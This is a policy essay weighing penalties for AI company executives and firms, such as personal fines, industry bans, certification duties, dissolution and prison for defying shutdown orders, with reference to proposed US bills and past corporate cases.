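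ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes three tiers of licence, and its international plan, *A Narrow Path*, would let a regulator prosecute individuals and dissolve companies. The Future of Life Institute has published two approaches. Aguirre's includes criminal penalties for the worst misconduct by executives and board members, while Tsalidis's focuses on making developers pay for catastrophic harm without victims having to prove negligence.

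AI companies' public statements in the summer of 2026 concerned permission to release models. According to Transformer, Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. When OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" but said the company was working with officials towards a general release. Neither position commits the company to accepting prison for its staff.

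Free-market and civil-liberties critics mostly object to the permit itself. Duffield calls it a prior restraint, FIRE fears that vague rules will suppress lawful outputs, and Schlangen wants the law to address harm that systems have caused. Punishing the company instead of the executive would not answer most of these objections.

Legal scholars and economists are more willing to combine the two kinds of liability. Arlen and Kraakman write that the literature has largely tried to explain why both firms and culpable employees should be liable. Slabe discusses two other scholars who would act against the company. Gabriel Weil wants developers to pay for any damage their models cause, however careful they were, as keepers of wild animals do. Mihailis Diamantis would treat what a company's AI does as the company's own conduct. Mark and Scher support an approval system but advise legislators to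 choose rules that courts will uphold and that are unlikely to provoke lawsuits. Prison terms make that harder because courts apply a stricter vagueness test to criminal laws.

### Penalties between a company fine and prison

| Design | Can the company bear it for the person? | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Fine on the individual | Yes, unless the law forbids it | People who gain more than they own |
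| Ban from the industry | No, though it can pay her afterwards | Founders who can afford to retire |
| Named responsible executive | Depends on the penalty attached | Companies that appoint a scapegoat |
| Signed certification | Depends on the penalty attached | Executives who rely on signatures from below |
| Dissolution of the company | Not applicable | Leaders who start again elsewhere |
| Prison only for defying an order | No | Runs the government doesn't know about |

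Personal fines can deter more than they could in 1993, when Polinsky and Shavell doubted that even top executives would usually be worth several million dollars. Some founders of AI companies are now worth billions. But if an executive stands to gain $100 million from an offence and has a 20 per cent chance of conviction, the fine has to exceed $500 million to deter them, and few people below the founders could pay that.

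A ban can hurt an executive more than a criminal sentence, as one American drug case shows. In 2007, three executives of Purdue Frederick, which sold the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty to misdemeanours under the responsible corporate officer doctrine. None went to prison, but the government excluded them from federal health programmes for 12 years, which made them almost unemployable in the industry. An appeals court later held that officials could exclude them but had not properly justified the length of the exclusion. A ban on supervising large training runs could work the same way, and it would be easier to reverse than a prison term if the court had made a mistake.

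One employee may know the size of a training run while another knows whether the company has a permit. The law can address this by naming an executive who must check both, or by requiring an executive to certify that both were checked. A company might respond by naming a well-paid junior employee with no influence, so the law should require that the named person have the power to stop any run. An executive who has to certify can ask her subordinates to sign statements of their own and then blame them for errors, so she should have to keep records of what she checked herself.

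*Dissolution.* Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, collapsed after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and nearly all its staff. An executive whose conviction is overturned can at least be released from prison. Dissolving an AI developer would also leave its researchers free to join a competitor, and somebody would have to guard or destroy its model weights.

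Making it a crime to defy a direct order, as the FRONTIER Act does, gives people the fairest warning. The engineer in the opening case could go to prison only for continuing after he knew of an order to stop, not for misreading a threshold. This design also suits cases where daily fines are too low to deter a company. The AI Kill Switch Act caps fines at $20 million a day, so a company that gained $5 billion by defying a shutdown order would still profit if it held out for less than 250 days.

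The Kill Switch Act also has a gap. According to Rep. Lieu's office, it would generally apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. A new company could spend $270 million on its first model and fall outside the bill because it had nothing to sell yet. A law making it a crime to defy an order could cover that company's leaders whatever its revenue, but only if the government learned of the training run in time.

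### Where the sides really part

Supporters and opponents of prison disagree most about whether the law can wait for harm. Slabe's offence applies once an AI system has caused serious damage, so prosecutors can identify a victim and measure the damage. Sanders and Casar think the first serious failure could leave nobody able to recover. People who share that fear see no use in trying a company afterwards, while to those who find it far-fetched, imprisoning an executive over a model that hurt nobody looks cruel.

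Supporters and opponents also disagree about what to conclude when an executive trains a model without a permit. If the agency tests for real dangers and approves safe plans quickly, an executive who avoids it is probably hiding something or doesn't care about the dangers. If the agency is slow, arbitrary or hostile, she may have had good reasons to avoid it, and her crime is mainly disobedience. People can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same defendant depending on how much they trust the statute.

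The remaining dispute is about power, with campaigners more afraid of a few companies that no fine can control and critics more afraid of a government that can imprison the people who run them. A company penalty large enough to matter would give officials much of the same leverage as the threat of prison, so a critic who fears political abuse can't consistently object to prison while accepting a $10 billion fine at an agency's discretion. A campaigner who wants prison sentences also has to be willing to give that power to an administration she distrusts.
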